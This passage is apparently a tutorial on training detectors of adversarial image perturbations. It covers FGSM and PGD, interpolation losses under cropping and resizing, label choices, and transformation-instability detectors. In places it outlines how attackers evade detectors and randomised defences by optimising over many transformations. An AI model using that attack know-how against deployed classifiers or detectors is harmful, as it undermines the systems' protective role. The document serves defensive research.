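# Data augmentation and regularisation for training detectors of adversarial perturbations

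## What a perturbation detector learns from

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ that an attacker adds to an image x so that an image classifier, called the target classifier, mislabels x + δ. The two images usually look the same to a person. An adversarial perturbation detector is a second classifier that outputs the probability that an image contains such a perturbation, so that the system using it can reject the image or refer it to a person.

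Engineers who train image classifiers routinely crop, resize and recolour the training pictures at random to stop the model from memorising them. This is risky when training a detector, because detectors often rely on a faint pattern in the pixels that cropping and resizing can weaken, displace or remove.

### Perturbations and budgets

An attacker has a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated measure of size. The L∞ norm, which *Feature Squeezing* (2017) describes for one common attack, applies the same limit to each input value separately. An 8-bit image stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. For example, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

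In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why very small changes to an image can mislead a classifier. If a unit in the classifier computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by ε·m·n. The limit on each change stays fixed as n grows, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the total shift can be large. Random noise of the same size has almost no such effect, because its changes cancel on average. The classifier is therefore misled by how the changes are arranged across the image, and a detector has to pick up that arrangement beneath much stronger image content. Critics of this linear account point out that the unperturbed sum can also grow with n, but the description of the signal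 as faint and widely spread holds whether or not they are right.

Two attacks recur throughout the literature on detectors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε on every pixel value, in whichever direction raises the target classifier's loss J for the true label y:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a random point inside the budget. It then takes many smaller steps of the same kind, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it.

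### The standard training procedure

Supervised training on clean and adversarial examples remains one of three broad families of detection method in the classification that *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) gives. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, set out an early version of it in full:

1. Train the target classifier on clean images in the usual way.
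2. Use one attack to make one adversarial copy of each training image. The result is a balanced set, twice the original size, in which clean images have label 0 and perturbed images label 1.
3. Freeze the classifier's weights and attach a small network, the detector, to one of its inner layers.
4. Train only the detector, with binary cross-entropy as the loss.

Write h(x) for the classifier's activations at the chosen layer, D for the detector's output between 0 and 1, and N for the number of original images. The loss is then

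L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log(1 − D(h(xᵢ))) + log D(h(xᵢ + δᵢ)) ]

The first term of the loss grows when the detector gives a clean image a high probability of being perturbed, and the second grows when it gives a perturbed image a low one. A detector that has learnt nothing and outputs 0.5 for every image has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and is right half the time. Freezing the classifier preserves its accuracy and the weights that the attack used to compute the perturbations.

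Metzen and colleagues first tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, using a 32-layer residual network that classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly. They attacked the network with FGSM, with an iterative attack that resembles PGD but starts from the image itself, and with DeepFool, which moves an image towards the nearest class boundary until the predicted class changes. The first two attacks had L∞ budgets of 1 to 4 grey levels. On a half-clean, half-perturbed test set, detection accuracy exceeded 80% for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and 90% for every attack that reduced it below 10%. The detector worked best on FGSM and the iterative attack when attached to a middle layer that kept the image's full spatial resolution, and on DeepFool when attached to a deeper layer.

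The second experiment used larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes and a different classifier, VGG16. Detection accuracy was 85% or more in every setting except one. Against the iterative attack under the L2 norm (which caps the overall size of δ instead of each pixel's change), the detector trained at the smallest budget, 400, never rose above chance (50%). A detector trained on the same attack at a budget of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the budget-400 images, so those images contained a detectable signal that the first detector had not learned to use. Metzen and colleagues suspected that training had got stuck in bad local optima or on plateaus in the loss. The test set held only 500 images and their perturbed copies, so a difference of a couple of points between two settings may be random, but the difference between 50% and 78% is far too large for that.

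These 2017 results are for fixed attacks, which take no account of the detector. In a 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues report that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found a relatively high false-positive rate (the share of clean images that the detector flags) when they tested the method against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner also evaded the detector with perturbations crafted on a substitute model, and disputed the claim that training it needed little tuning. Metzen and colleagues had already found that their detector could perform close to chance when the attack was also optimised against it, so recent papers such as *GraphRectify* (2026) include detector-aware attacks in their final evaluation.

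### Reading pixels and reading features

Metzen's detector is a feature-reading detector, which takes the target classifier's internal activations as input. A pixel-reading detector instead takes the image itself or a residual computed from it (an estimate of the perturbation). Gong, Wang and Ku built a pixel-reading detector the same year, in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins* (2017). They also used balanced 0/1 training data, but trained a separate network on the images. They reported over 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two sets of digit images when training and test attacks matched. According to Wiyatno and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner later found that this detector also had high false-positive rates on CIFAR-10.

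A more recent detector, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reduces each image to 51 statistics and classifies them with a small conventional classifier, without access to the target model. Nine of the statistics describe the image's frequency spectrum, where fine detail appears as high frequencies, and 39 describe its gradients, meaning how sharply and in which direction brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The most useful statistics included the share of energy in the middle frequencies and the disorder of the whole spectrum, so fine texture matters, but not all the evidence is at the finest scale. On perturbations made to break the safeguards of vision-language models, accuracy rose from 86.82% at a budget of 16/255 to 98.20% with no limit on the perturbation's size, as one would expect if larger perturbations contain more detectable evidence.

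A detector that reads features, unlike one that reads pixels, takes input that depends on the target classifier. *GraphRectify* points out that changing the classifier may alter both the number and the distribution of the values the detector receives.

The same augmentation can affect pixel-reading and feature-reading detectors differently. Suppose an engineer cuts a patch out of a perturbed image and does not resize it. The patch keeps the attacker's exact pixel values, so a pixel-reading detector that accepts small inputs loses area but no detail. The target classifier, however, now receives an image whose contents have shifted and lost their surroundings. The attack computed δ for the whole image, so the piece of δ that remains may no longer change the classifier's inner activations in the same way. A feature-reading detector could then receive an example with label 1 whose activations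 look much like those of a clean image. This is inferred from how the two designs work, and an engineer would still want to measure the effect for a given detector, but it is reason enough not to copy an augmentation recipe from one kind to the other.

### Two meanings of the label

An image can be called "adversarial" because it contains a perturbation or because that perturbation makes the target classifier err. A presence label follows the first definition, so it stays at 1 even if the classifier is correct. A success label is 1 only if the perturbation still causes an error.

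Metzen and colleagues trained with presence labels, giving every attacked image label 1. If an attack reduces the classifier's accuracy to 30%, about three in ten attacked images are still classified correctly but count as positives. In the tests with detector-aware attacks, Metzen and colleagues dropped every attacked image that the classifier still got right and scored the detector on clean images against successful attacks. Otherwise, an attacker who cares only about evading the detector could succeed trivially by leaving the image alone. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also counts successful attacks, and reports how many its detector catches when the threshold wrongly rejects 5% of clean inputs.

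A security team that wants to know whether someone is tampering with its inputs needs presence labels, which record whether an input contains a perturbation. A team that only wants to prevent misclassification may prefer success labels, which record whether the perturbation fools the target classifier. The choice affects whether a label stays correct after augmentation. If a slight rotation stops a perturbation from working but leaves most of its pattern in place, the presence label is still correct but the success label is now wrong, and someone has to run the target classifier again to find out.

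### Why a detector needs augmentation and regularisation

Augmentation makes random changes to training examples that should leave their labels correct. Goodfellow and colleagues described the usual kind as transformations, such as translations, that the designer expects to occur in the test set. A cat moved ten pixels to the left is still a cat, and a model trained on many positions cannot rely on any one of them. Regularisation is broader. It covers any constraint on training that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training set, such as a penalty on large weights or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

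The standard procedure lets a detector fit many incidental features of its training data. In the ImageNet experiment, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector for 500 epochs on 10,000 images, so each image appeared 500 times with the same perturbation. All the positive examples came from one attack at one perturbation budget. The loss does not distinguish general signs of tampering from features specific to that attack.

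The perturbation budget is the clearest example of how training data affects what a detector catches. Gong and colleagues trained their pixel-based detector on FGSM images at ε = 0.03, which is between 7 and 8 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. It caught 99.97% of test perturbations at that budget and all of those at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. Metzen and colleagues found the same pattern with their feature-based detectors, which worked much better on budgets larger than those in training than on smaller ones.

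Detectors can also specialise in one attack. Gong and colleagues found that a detector trained on FGSM did poorly on JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time, and vice versa. Training on both brought accuracy above 99% on each. In the ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on FGSM was 89% accurate on FGSM and 61% on the L2 form of DeepFool, while one trained on the L∞ form of DeepFool was at least 81% accurate on all five attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred badly. There is also evidence that attacks leave recognisable patterns in their perturbations, because a classifier can be trained to identify which attack was used. *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples* (2023) reports 85% accuracy for such a classifier when it worked from a JPEG-based estimate of the perturbation, falling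 to 72% when several more closely spaced budgets were added.

Newer detectors generalise better to attacks they were not trained on, though some still lose accuracy. Yang and colleagues report 97.8% to 99.75% accuracy when training and test attacks match, and 86.17% to 99.6% when they differ. At 86.17%, the detector still ranked perturbed images above clean ones almost perfectly (an AUC of 99.19%), so much of the loss came from a poorly fitted decision threshold. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports strong detection of four unseen attacks after training on PGD alone. In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), a detector trained on single-step gradient attacks and PGD reached 97.5% accuracy on the unseen Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 49.5% to 90% for four older methods. Because these detectors also use different signals,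 the gains are weak evidence about which part of the training was responsible.

A detector can also learn accidental differences between clean and attacked images that have nothing to do with the attack. Wiyatno and colleagues repeat an example from Carlini and Wagner about MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a perfectly black background. The background pixels are zero in clean images but usually not in attacked ones, so a method that seems to recognise attacks may only be checking whether the background is black. File formats can cause the same problem. If the clean images come from JPEG files and the perturbed copies go straight from memory to a lossless format, the clean images will have intact JPEG compression marks, while the perturbed copies will have changes on top of those marks. A detector that learns this difference will score well until someone compresses an attacked image.

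A detector needs variety in training at least as much as an ordinary classifier does, but the usual sources of variety come from classification tasks, where fine detail does not matter. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial perturbations as augmentation when they trained a digit classifier on FGSM images with the original class labels, and its test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. That classifier had to learn to ignore the perturbation, which is the only thing that separates label 1 from label 0 for a detector.

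Augmentation that suits a classifier can erase the perturbations a detector needs to learn from. A random resized crop, for example, cuts out a random part of an image and resizes it to a fixed size, computing new pixel values as weighted averages of old ones. This averaging can cancel changes of opposite sign in neighbouring pixels. The animal in the picture stays recognisable, but a perturbation of a few grey levels may be lost, leaving the training set with images that have label 1 but little or no perturbation. A detector trained on enough of these images learns to ignore fine pixel detail, as a classifier should, and so loses the evidence it needs. Training without augmentation avoids this problem but brings back the risk that the detector memorises one attack, one perturbation budget or one file format.

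## How cropping and resizing weaken or remove a perturbation

Cropping and resizing are linear operations. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, and the weights depend on position, not on image content. Resizing a perturbed image x + δ therefore gives the same result, apart from rounding, as resizing x and δ separately and adding the results, so we can analyse the perturbation separately.

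Cropping and resizing can change a perturbation in three ways. Interpolation averages neighbouring values, which makes the perturbation fainter. Rescaling stretches or compresses the pattern, which changes its spatial frequency. Cropping discards everything outside the crop and shifts the rest relative to any fixed grid that later processing uses.

A plain crop discards the pixels outside the crop window and shifts the rest without changing their values. A random resized crop also changes the scale, and the interpolation this requires generally alters the pixel values.

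Engineers still train detectors on random crops. In *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026) used random resized crops to 224 by 224 pixels and stated that their preprocessing steps "improve model robustness". They report no detector trained without the crops, and validation accuracy was 0.7 in most of the first ten epochs, so it is unclear from their results whether the crops helped or did harm.

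### Interpolation

Take one row of the perturbation, and suppose a resizing program needs a value at a point between two pixels, a fraction a of the way from pixel n to pixel n + 1. Linear interpolation gives

y[n] = (1 − a) · δ[n] + a · δ[n + 1]

To find out which patterns survive this, let δ be a wave that advances by w radians per pixel and so repeats every 2π/w pixels. The finest pattern that a row of pixels can hold has w = π and alternates between plus and minus. In complex notation the wave is δ[n] = e^(iwn), and substituting it gives the same wave multiplied by

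H(w) = (1 − a) + a · e^(iw)

The squared size of this factor is the share of the wave's energy that survives:

|H(w)|² = (1 − a)² + a² + 2a(1 − a) cos w = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos w)

An image has two axes, so the horizontal and vertical factors multiply. When a = 0, the new pixel falls exactly on an old one and nothing is lost. The loss is greatest at a = 1/2, halfway between two pixels, where the formula reduces to cos²(w/2). The finest pattern, which changes sign at every pixel, then vanishes because each new value is the average of two values of equal size and opposite sign.

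The surviving share of the wave's height, which is the square root of the energy share, depends heavily on how fine the pattern is:

| Pattern repeats every | Height left at a = 1/4 | Height left at a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 50% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 79% | 71% |
| 8 pixels | 94% | 92% |
| 32 pixels | 99.6% | 99.5% |

This is why the picture survives much better than the perturbation. A cat is recognisable mostly by its broad shape and gradual shading, which extend over tens of pixels and lose almost nothing. Sharp edges and fur lose some detail, but a person or a classifier can usually do without it. A perturbation made by FGSM can change sign from one pixel to the next, and the part that does so is at the top of the table.

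The effect is easiest to see when a program halves an image's width and height by replacing each 2-by-2 block of pixels with its average. This is the same as interpolating linearly with a = 1/2 on both axes and keeping every second result along each. Suppose the attacker has changed every pixel by either +4 or −4 grey levels.

- If the four signs in a block are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations. All four signs agree in 2 of them, so the average stays at ±4. In 8 of them one sign differs from the rest and the average is ±2. In the other 6 the changes cancel to 0. The standard deviation falls from 4 to 2.
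- If the signs form a checkerboard, every block contains two of each and the average is always 0.
- If the signs are constant within each 2-by-2 block, the average stays at ±4 and the perturbation loses nothing.

The last result depends on alignment. Shifting the same perturbation by one pixel on both axes makes each average take one pixel from each of four neighbouring patches. If the patches have independent signs, the standard deviation is 2 again. A random crop before the resize sets this alignment at random, so the same perturbation can keep its full strength in one epoch and be reduced to half in the next.

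Enlarging an image weakens a perturbation less on average, because the offset a varies from pixel to pixel. If a is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a perturbation of independent ±4 changes has a standard deviation of about 2.7 after enlargement, and a checkerboard has one of about 1.3.

After resizing an 8-bit image, software rounds each pixel to a whole grey level. In the 2-by-2 example this does no further damage, because the averaged perturbation is always a whole number. But with a budget of one grey level, some averages are ±0.5, and a change of half a level either disappears or becomes a full level, depending on the underlying pixel value. A change of d grey levels, where d is less than 1, survives in roughly a fraction d of the pixels and vanishes from the others. Rounding also adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 grey levels to clean and perturbed images alike.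 This error is small compared with a perturbation of 2 levels, but it can hide one that interpolation has already reduced to a fraction of a level. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* (2017) treats resizing from the network's input size and rounding to whole numbers as basic processing that an attacker's perturbation must go through to be saved as an ordinary image file.

### Changes of scale

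Enlarging an image by a factor s makes every pattern in it repeat s times less often. Enlarging a 90-by-90 crop to 224 by 224 scales it by about 2.5, so a pattern that repeated every two pixels now repeats about every five. Even if the pattern lost no strength, it would look different to a detector trained on the original spacing. The FeatureLens detector, for example, relies partly on the share of an image's energy in the middle frequencies, and rescaling moves energy into and out of that band.

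Shrinking an image permanently discards detail. The finest pattern a row of pixels can hold alternates from pixel to pixel, so an image halved in size cannot keep any pattern that repeated in fewer than four input pixels. Antialiasing suppresses these fine patterns by averaging over enough input pixels before any samples are discarded. Without it, they reappear as false coarser patterns. For example, if a resizing program keeps every second pixel in each direction, a checkerboard of ±4 becomes a uniform change of +4 or −4. The perturbation keeps its full strength, but the detector receives only a slightly brighter or darker photograph.

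Programs can differ greatly in how they resize an image. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) measured which pixels of a 100-by-100 image contribute to one pixel of a 5-by-5 version by switching on one source pixel at a time. Each output pixel represents a block of 400 source pixels, but linear interpolation without antialiasing reads only four of them. An attacker can hide a second picture in the pixels that the program reads, so that the small image looks nothing like the large one. "Resize to 224" is therefore an incomplete description in a detector's training recipe, because the same setting can average a perturbation away in one library and pass a sparse sample of it at full strength in another.

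### Cropping and fixed grids

A 90-by-90 crop of a 224-by-224 image keeps about 16% of its area. If the perturbation is spread evenly and a detector adds up weak evidence from every pixel, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the area, so the crop keeps about 40% of it. If the perturbation is concentrated on one object, the crop may keep more than this or much less, depending on where the crop falls.

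The shift matters because later processing often works on a grid that starts at the top-left corner. JPEG compresses an image in 8-by-8 blocks, and many neural networks move their filters in steps of two or more pixels. A crop that begins three pixels from the edge moves the whole perturbation by three pixels relative to such a grid, so the target classifier receives a different alignment from the one the attacker computed δ for. *Traits & Transferability* shows this on a small scale.

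*Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) uses as its example one attacked photograph that a classifier wrongly labelled "tennis ball" with 75.65% confidence. Removing one row of pixels cut that confidence to 50.25%, and removing two more lines changed the label to "golden retriever". One photograph is weak evidence, but larger experiments suggest the same effect.

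### When the perturbation stops fooling the classifier

Transforming an attacked image may stop the perturbation from fooling the target classifier, or it may make the perturbation's trace too faint for a detector to find. These are different effects, and almost all the published measurements concern the target classifier.

The best-known experiments come from 2017, when several groups hoped to defend classifiers by transforming their inputs. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) attacked a ResNet-50 network trained on ImageNet with FGSM, an iterative version of it, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack. The attacker knew the network but not the defence. Guo and colleagues took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from each attacked image, enlarged each crop to 224 by 224 and averaged the network's 30 predictions. Without the crops,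 FGSM succeeded 80–90% of the time and the other attacks almost every time. With the crops, the network classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 76% of clean images without crops.

Guo and colleagues concluded that attacks are sensitive to the position and scale of the perturbation, but they also noted that the network had been trained on random resized crops, so it coped unusually well with cropped images of any kind. Part of the recovery may therefore come from this tolerance, and some may come from averaging 30 predictions. We could not infer from either effect how much of δ was left.

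In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues used much milder changes. They enlarged each 299-by-299 image to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame of zeros. They tested 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks had classified correctly. On clean images, the changes lowered the accuracy of one network, Inception-v3, from 100% to 97.3%.

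They also tested shifting and interpolation separately, using 500 images of 330 by 330 pixels. In one test they added a single row and column of zeros, which moved the image by one pixel without changing any of its pixel values. In the other they enlarged the image by one pixel in each direction. The figures below are Inception-v3's accuracy on the attacked images before and after each change.

| Attack | Random resizing and padding | One-pixel shift | One-pixel enlargement |
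|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 grey levels | 33.2% → 65.1% | 36.4% → 39.6% | 30.8% → 56.2% |
| FGSM, 10 grey levels | 33.0% → 52.4% | 34.5% → 38.8% | 36.4% → 51.0% |
| DeepFool | 0% → 98.3% | 0.9% → 97.2% | 2.6% → 99.4% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% → 96.9% | 0.8% → 70.2% | 2.6% → 97.8% |

The enlargement looks more damaging than the shift, but the comparison is uneven because the attacker had prepared each perturbation in the shift test to work at three of the four possible positions, and Xie and colleagues tested it at the fourth. *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection* provides better evidence. It compared random shifts of up to 10% of the image's side with crops offset by up to 10% and resized to the original dimensions. Cropping with resizing generally weakened the perturbations more than shifting did, and so did blurring, which also averages pixels.

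The DeepFool result under a one-pixel shift matters most for detection. The perturbation stopped fooling the classifier on almost every image, but its pixel values were all still present, so a detector that reads pixels could have found the same pattern one pixel over. Random brightness changes had a similar effect. When Xie and colleagues brightened or darkened whole images, Inception-v3 correctly classified 79.4% of the DeepFool images, even though adding a constant to every pixel leaves δ intact except where values hit the limits of the range.

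An inequality in Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, helps to explain why so little is enough. A classifier gives each class a raw score, or logit, and chooses the highest. Let γ be the gap between the top two logits, and let Δ be the list of changes in all the logits when someone transforms the image. The predicted class can change only if

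γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of Δ, the square root of the sum of its squares. For another class to overtake the leader, the leader's fall and the rival's rise must together cover the gap, and two changes can add up to at most √2 times the length of the whole list. DeepFool stops just past the class boundary, so it tends to leave a very small γ, and almost any disturbance can push the image back. An attacker who goes further past the boundary gets a sturdier perturbation.

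Attackers can also plan for the transformation. When Xie and colleagues let the attacker optimise over 21 combinations of size and position, Inception-v3's accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack fell from 96.9% to 62.9%, though on a smaller set of images. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues attacked the cropping defence of Guo and colleagues and two other randomised defences with full knowledge of how they worked. They defeated all three by optimising the perturbation over many random transformations at once. More randomness only forced the attacker to use more steps or a larger perturbation.

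Attackers can also use perturbations to fool detectors of AI-generated images, and recent results show that ordinary processing often leaves these attacks partly effective. In *RAID* (2025), JPEG compression at quality 75 reduced the attack's success rate from 86.5–97.6% to 45.2–67.2% on detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that light compression or blur weakened its perturbations slightly, but the detectors generally still misclassified the attacked images.

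### When the trace becomes undetectable

If a transformed image still fools the classifier and the transformed clean image does not, some of the perturbation must remain. But a transformed image that no longer fools the classifier may still contain the perturbation, as the one-pixel shift shows. This affects how to label transformed training examples. It also means we can't use the 2017 defence experiments to determine how much evidence a random resized crop removes for a detector.

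A simple calculation gives some idea. Suppose the photograph contains random noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, with standard deviation σ, and suppose a detector knows exactly which pattern to look for. The best it can do then depends on the perturbation's total energy (the sum of its squared values) divided by σ². Averaging 2-by-2 blocks halves the noise as well as the perturbation, so the loss is smaller than the fall from 4 to 2 grey levels might suggest:

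- With independent signs, the ratio of perturbation to noise in each pixel stays the same, but only a quarter of the pixels remain. The total falls to a quarter, as it would if someone had cropped away three-quarters of the image.
- With a checkerboard, the total falls to zero, and no detector can recover it.
- With constant, aligned 2-by-2 blocks, the noise halves while the perturbation keeps its strength, which exactly makes up for the lost pixels. The total does not change.

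Rounding makes this somewhat worse because its error does not shrink with the rest of the noise. A real detector also has to learn the pattern from examples and separate it from the photograph's texture, so it will fall short of the calculated limit.

Enlarging an image, unlike shrinking it, usually preserves most of the information in a perturbation, though it leaves the perturbation fainter and more stretched out. The new image has more pixels than the old one, and when the enlargement is substantial, someone who knows the interpolation method can usually compute the original values, apart from rounding. If an engineer makes perturbations at 224 by 224 pixels, crops the images and resizes the crops back to 224 by 224, the permanent losses come mainly from the discarded area and from rounding. The mismatch between training and use may be a larger problem, because the detector is trained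 on perturbations that interpolation has smoothed and stretched by a different factor each time, and then has to recognise sharp ones at their original scale. If the source images are larger than the detector's input, resizing may shrink the crops instead, which permanently removes fine patterns.

There seem to be no published results comparing a perturbation detector's accuracy on the same images before and after resizing. The risk of losing accuracy should be greatest for detectors that rely on fine pixel statistics. For instance, *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) adopts Goodfellow and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as "accidental steganography" and detects them with methods made for finding hidden messages in images. Such methods usually measure differences between neighbouring pixels, which interpolation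 changes.

The closest measurements come from detectors of AI-generated images, which also look for weak traces in pixels. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tested five of them on resized images without retraining. Reducing the scale factor from 0.75 to 0.50 lowered balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on real and generated images) from 72.7% to 63.1% for DRCT and from 82.2% to 75.4% for DDA. The other three detectors lost less than one percentage point. In *Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection Against Real-World Perturbations* (2025), resizing test images to 224 by 224 was the hardest condition, harder than combined perturbations that lowered the detectors' average precision by 6 to 18 points.

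These results make it plausible that resizing harms some perturbation detectors badly and others very little. We can't use them to estimate the size of the harm, because the traces that image generators leave may be coarser or finer than an attacker's δ. The results also come from resizing images before they reach an already trained detector, whereas augmentation is applied during training, when the detector can adapt to it.

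### Perturbations that survive

The interpolation formula applies to coarse perturbations as well as fine ones. If an attacker restricts δ to patterns that repeat every 32 pixels, interpolation reduces their amplitude by at most about half a percent per axis, so a random resized crop would leave them almost as strong as before. The crop would still change their scale and remove any part outside the cropped area.

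Some perturbations also keep fooling the classifier after augmentation. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of perturbation. Some add or remove features that help predict the class across the dataset, though people do not notice them. Others exploit irregularities in one trained network, which they call adversarial bugs. Training with random augmentation strongly encourages a classifier to rely on features that augmentation leaves unchanged, so Crawford and colleagues expect a perturbation built from such features to be about as stable under augmentation as a natural image.

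One test on CIFAR-10 used a 100-step PGD attack that targeted a chosen wrong class with a budget of 16/255. After the images were augmented with the flips, random crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, the network still gave the attacker's chosen class for 95.1% of them. A second set of perturbations fooled the attacked network, but a group of separately trained copies still classified the images correctly. Only 3.9% of these perturbations kept the chosen class after augmentation, and 85.7% returned to the original class.

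The 95.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that augmentation generally disables attacks, but the conditions were quite different from those of the 2017 experiments. Here the perturbation budget is twice the common 8/255, PGD continues to perturb the image after it has crossed the class boundary, and the images are only 32 pixels wide. Guo and colleagues took small crops of much larger images and enlarged them by a factor of 2.5, which is probably a harsher test.

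The perturbation budget seems to matter most. Crawford and colleagues scored each successful attack by how much it changed the average output of four separately trained copies of the network. A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means a change as large as the usual difference between natural images of the two classes. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks scored below 0.10, which marks them as bugs or close to it. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Weak perturbations are therefore more likely to stop working after augmentation, and they are also the easiest for interpolation and rounding to reduce below a detectable level. However, the study measured the classifier's outputs, not a detector's, so a perturbation that stopped working in these tests may still have left a trace that a detector could easily find.

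### Using instability as a detection signal

If attacked images change class more easily than clean ones when someone rotates or shifts them, a detector can look for that instability directly. Tian, Yang and Cai (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples through Image Transformation*, built one for MNIST and CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Shift each image by 0, 1 or 2 pixels up, down, left or right, which gives nine versions.
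2. Rotate each version by five fixed angles, from −30° to 30° for digits and from −50° to 50° for photographs, which makes 45 copies.
3. Run the target classifier on every copy and record its ten logits.
4. Join the results into a list of 450 numbers, and train a small network to classify the list as clean or attacked.

The detector takes the target classifier's outputs as input, not pixels, so it is closer to a feature-based detector than to a pixel-based one. Tian and colleagues trained and tested it only on attacked images that fooled the classifier and clean images that the classifier got right, which amounts to using success labels. Leaving out misclassified clean images also makes the task easier, because clean images that are hard for the classifier are the most likely to change class and cause false alarms.

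Tian and colleagues' detector caught nearly 99% of Carlini–Wagner attacks that did not take it into account. It also caught 96.7% to 99.9% of images made by FGSM and by an iterative version of it, without having trained on either. An attacker who knew the detector and its angles could evade it almost completely. Tian and colleagues therefore drew each angle at random from within 5° of its usual value, which brought detection of informed attacks back to around 70% or more, and to 85% in one comparison on MNIST. The informed attacks also needed larger perturbations, averaging 2.55 instead of 1.94 in that comparison.

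The 70% figure is probably optimistic. The attacker in these tests prepared each image for one random draw of angles and failed when the detector drew new ones. Sharad and colleagues later attacked other randomised defences successfully by optimising over many draws at once. The informed attacks were also tested on few images, with 100 per setting on CIFAR-10.

Other researchers found the same instability with simpler transformations. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) compared a classifier's five most likely classes before and after compression, scaling, blurring and rotation. The classes changed more clearly for attacked images, although a 3-by-3 blur also changed them for too many normal images. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) shrank each image gradually over 60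 steps and checked whether the prediction changed, which correctly identified 85.3% of attacked images and all the clean ones. BEYOND, a 2024 detector, uses a large separate network to compare features across augmented copies of an image, so it needs no attacked images for training. According to *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), in one comparison that network adds almost twelve times as many parameters as the target classifier has.

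Kalita and Singh tested whether such checks detect anything that the classifier's confidence does not. They applied six mild changes to each image (rotation, brightness, noise, contrast, blur and JPEG compression) and scored how well the prediction and its confidence held up. The score was worse than confidence alone at spotting ordinary mistakes on clean images, and it required 8 to 15 times the computation with one group of networks. For PGD attacks at a budget of 2/255, it separated attacked from clean images with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. The AUC for confidence was below 0.5 because the classifier was usually more confident about the attacked images than the clean ones. An attacker who also optimised for stability could evade the check, but succeeded much less often at fooling the classifier.

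Instability has causes other than attacks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) combined 24 measurements of how deepfake detectors responded to altered copies of an image. Together they separated clean from attacked images well. However, resaving an image as a JPEG produced much the same pattern of measurements as an attack, and real photographs saved at low JPEG quality almost always caused false alarms.

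Random resized crops are a particular problem for a detector that looks for changes in the classifier's prediction between an image and its transformed copies. Cropping and resizing an attacked image before the detector makes its copies may restore the correct prediction. The predictions for the copies will then match one another, as they do for a clean image.

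## Choosing image transformations that keep the perturbation and its label

How much a transformation such as a random resized crop harms the training signal depends largely on whether it comes before or after the attack. A transformation applied after the attack acts on the perturbation δ as well as the photograph, and may weaken δ or cut part of it away. Transforming the image first avoids this, because the attack then computes a new δ for the transformed image and the detector trains on it at full strength.

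### Transforming before or after the attack

Let t be a transformation, such as a crop followed by a resize. In the transform-first order, the engineer computes t(x), attacks the result, and trains on t(x) with label 0 and t(x) + δ with label 1. The perturbation has the full budget and is not interpolated. The presence label is correct by construction, and one run of the target classifier on t(x) + δ gives the success label. In the attack-first order, the engineer attacks x once, stores x + δ, and trains on t(x) and t(x + δ). The presence label then depends on how much of δ survives t, and the engineer has to rerun the classifier after every random transformation to get the success label.

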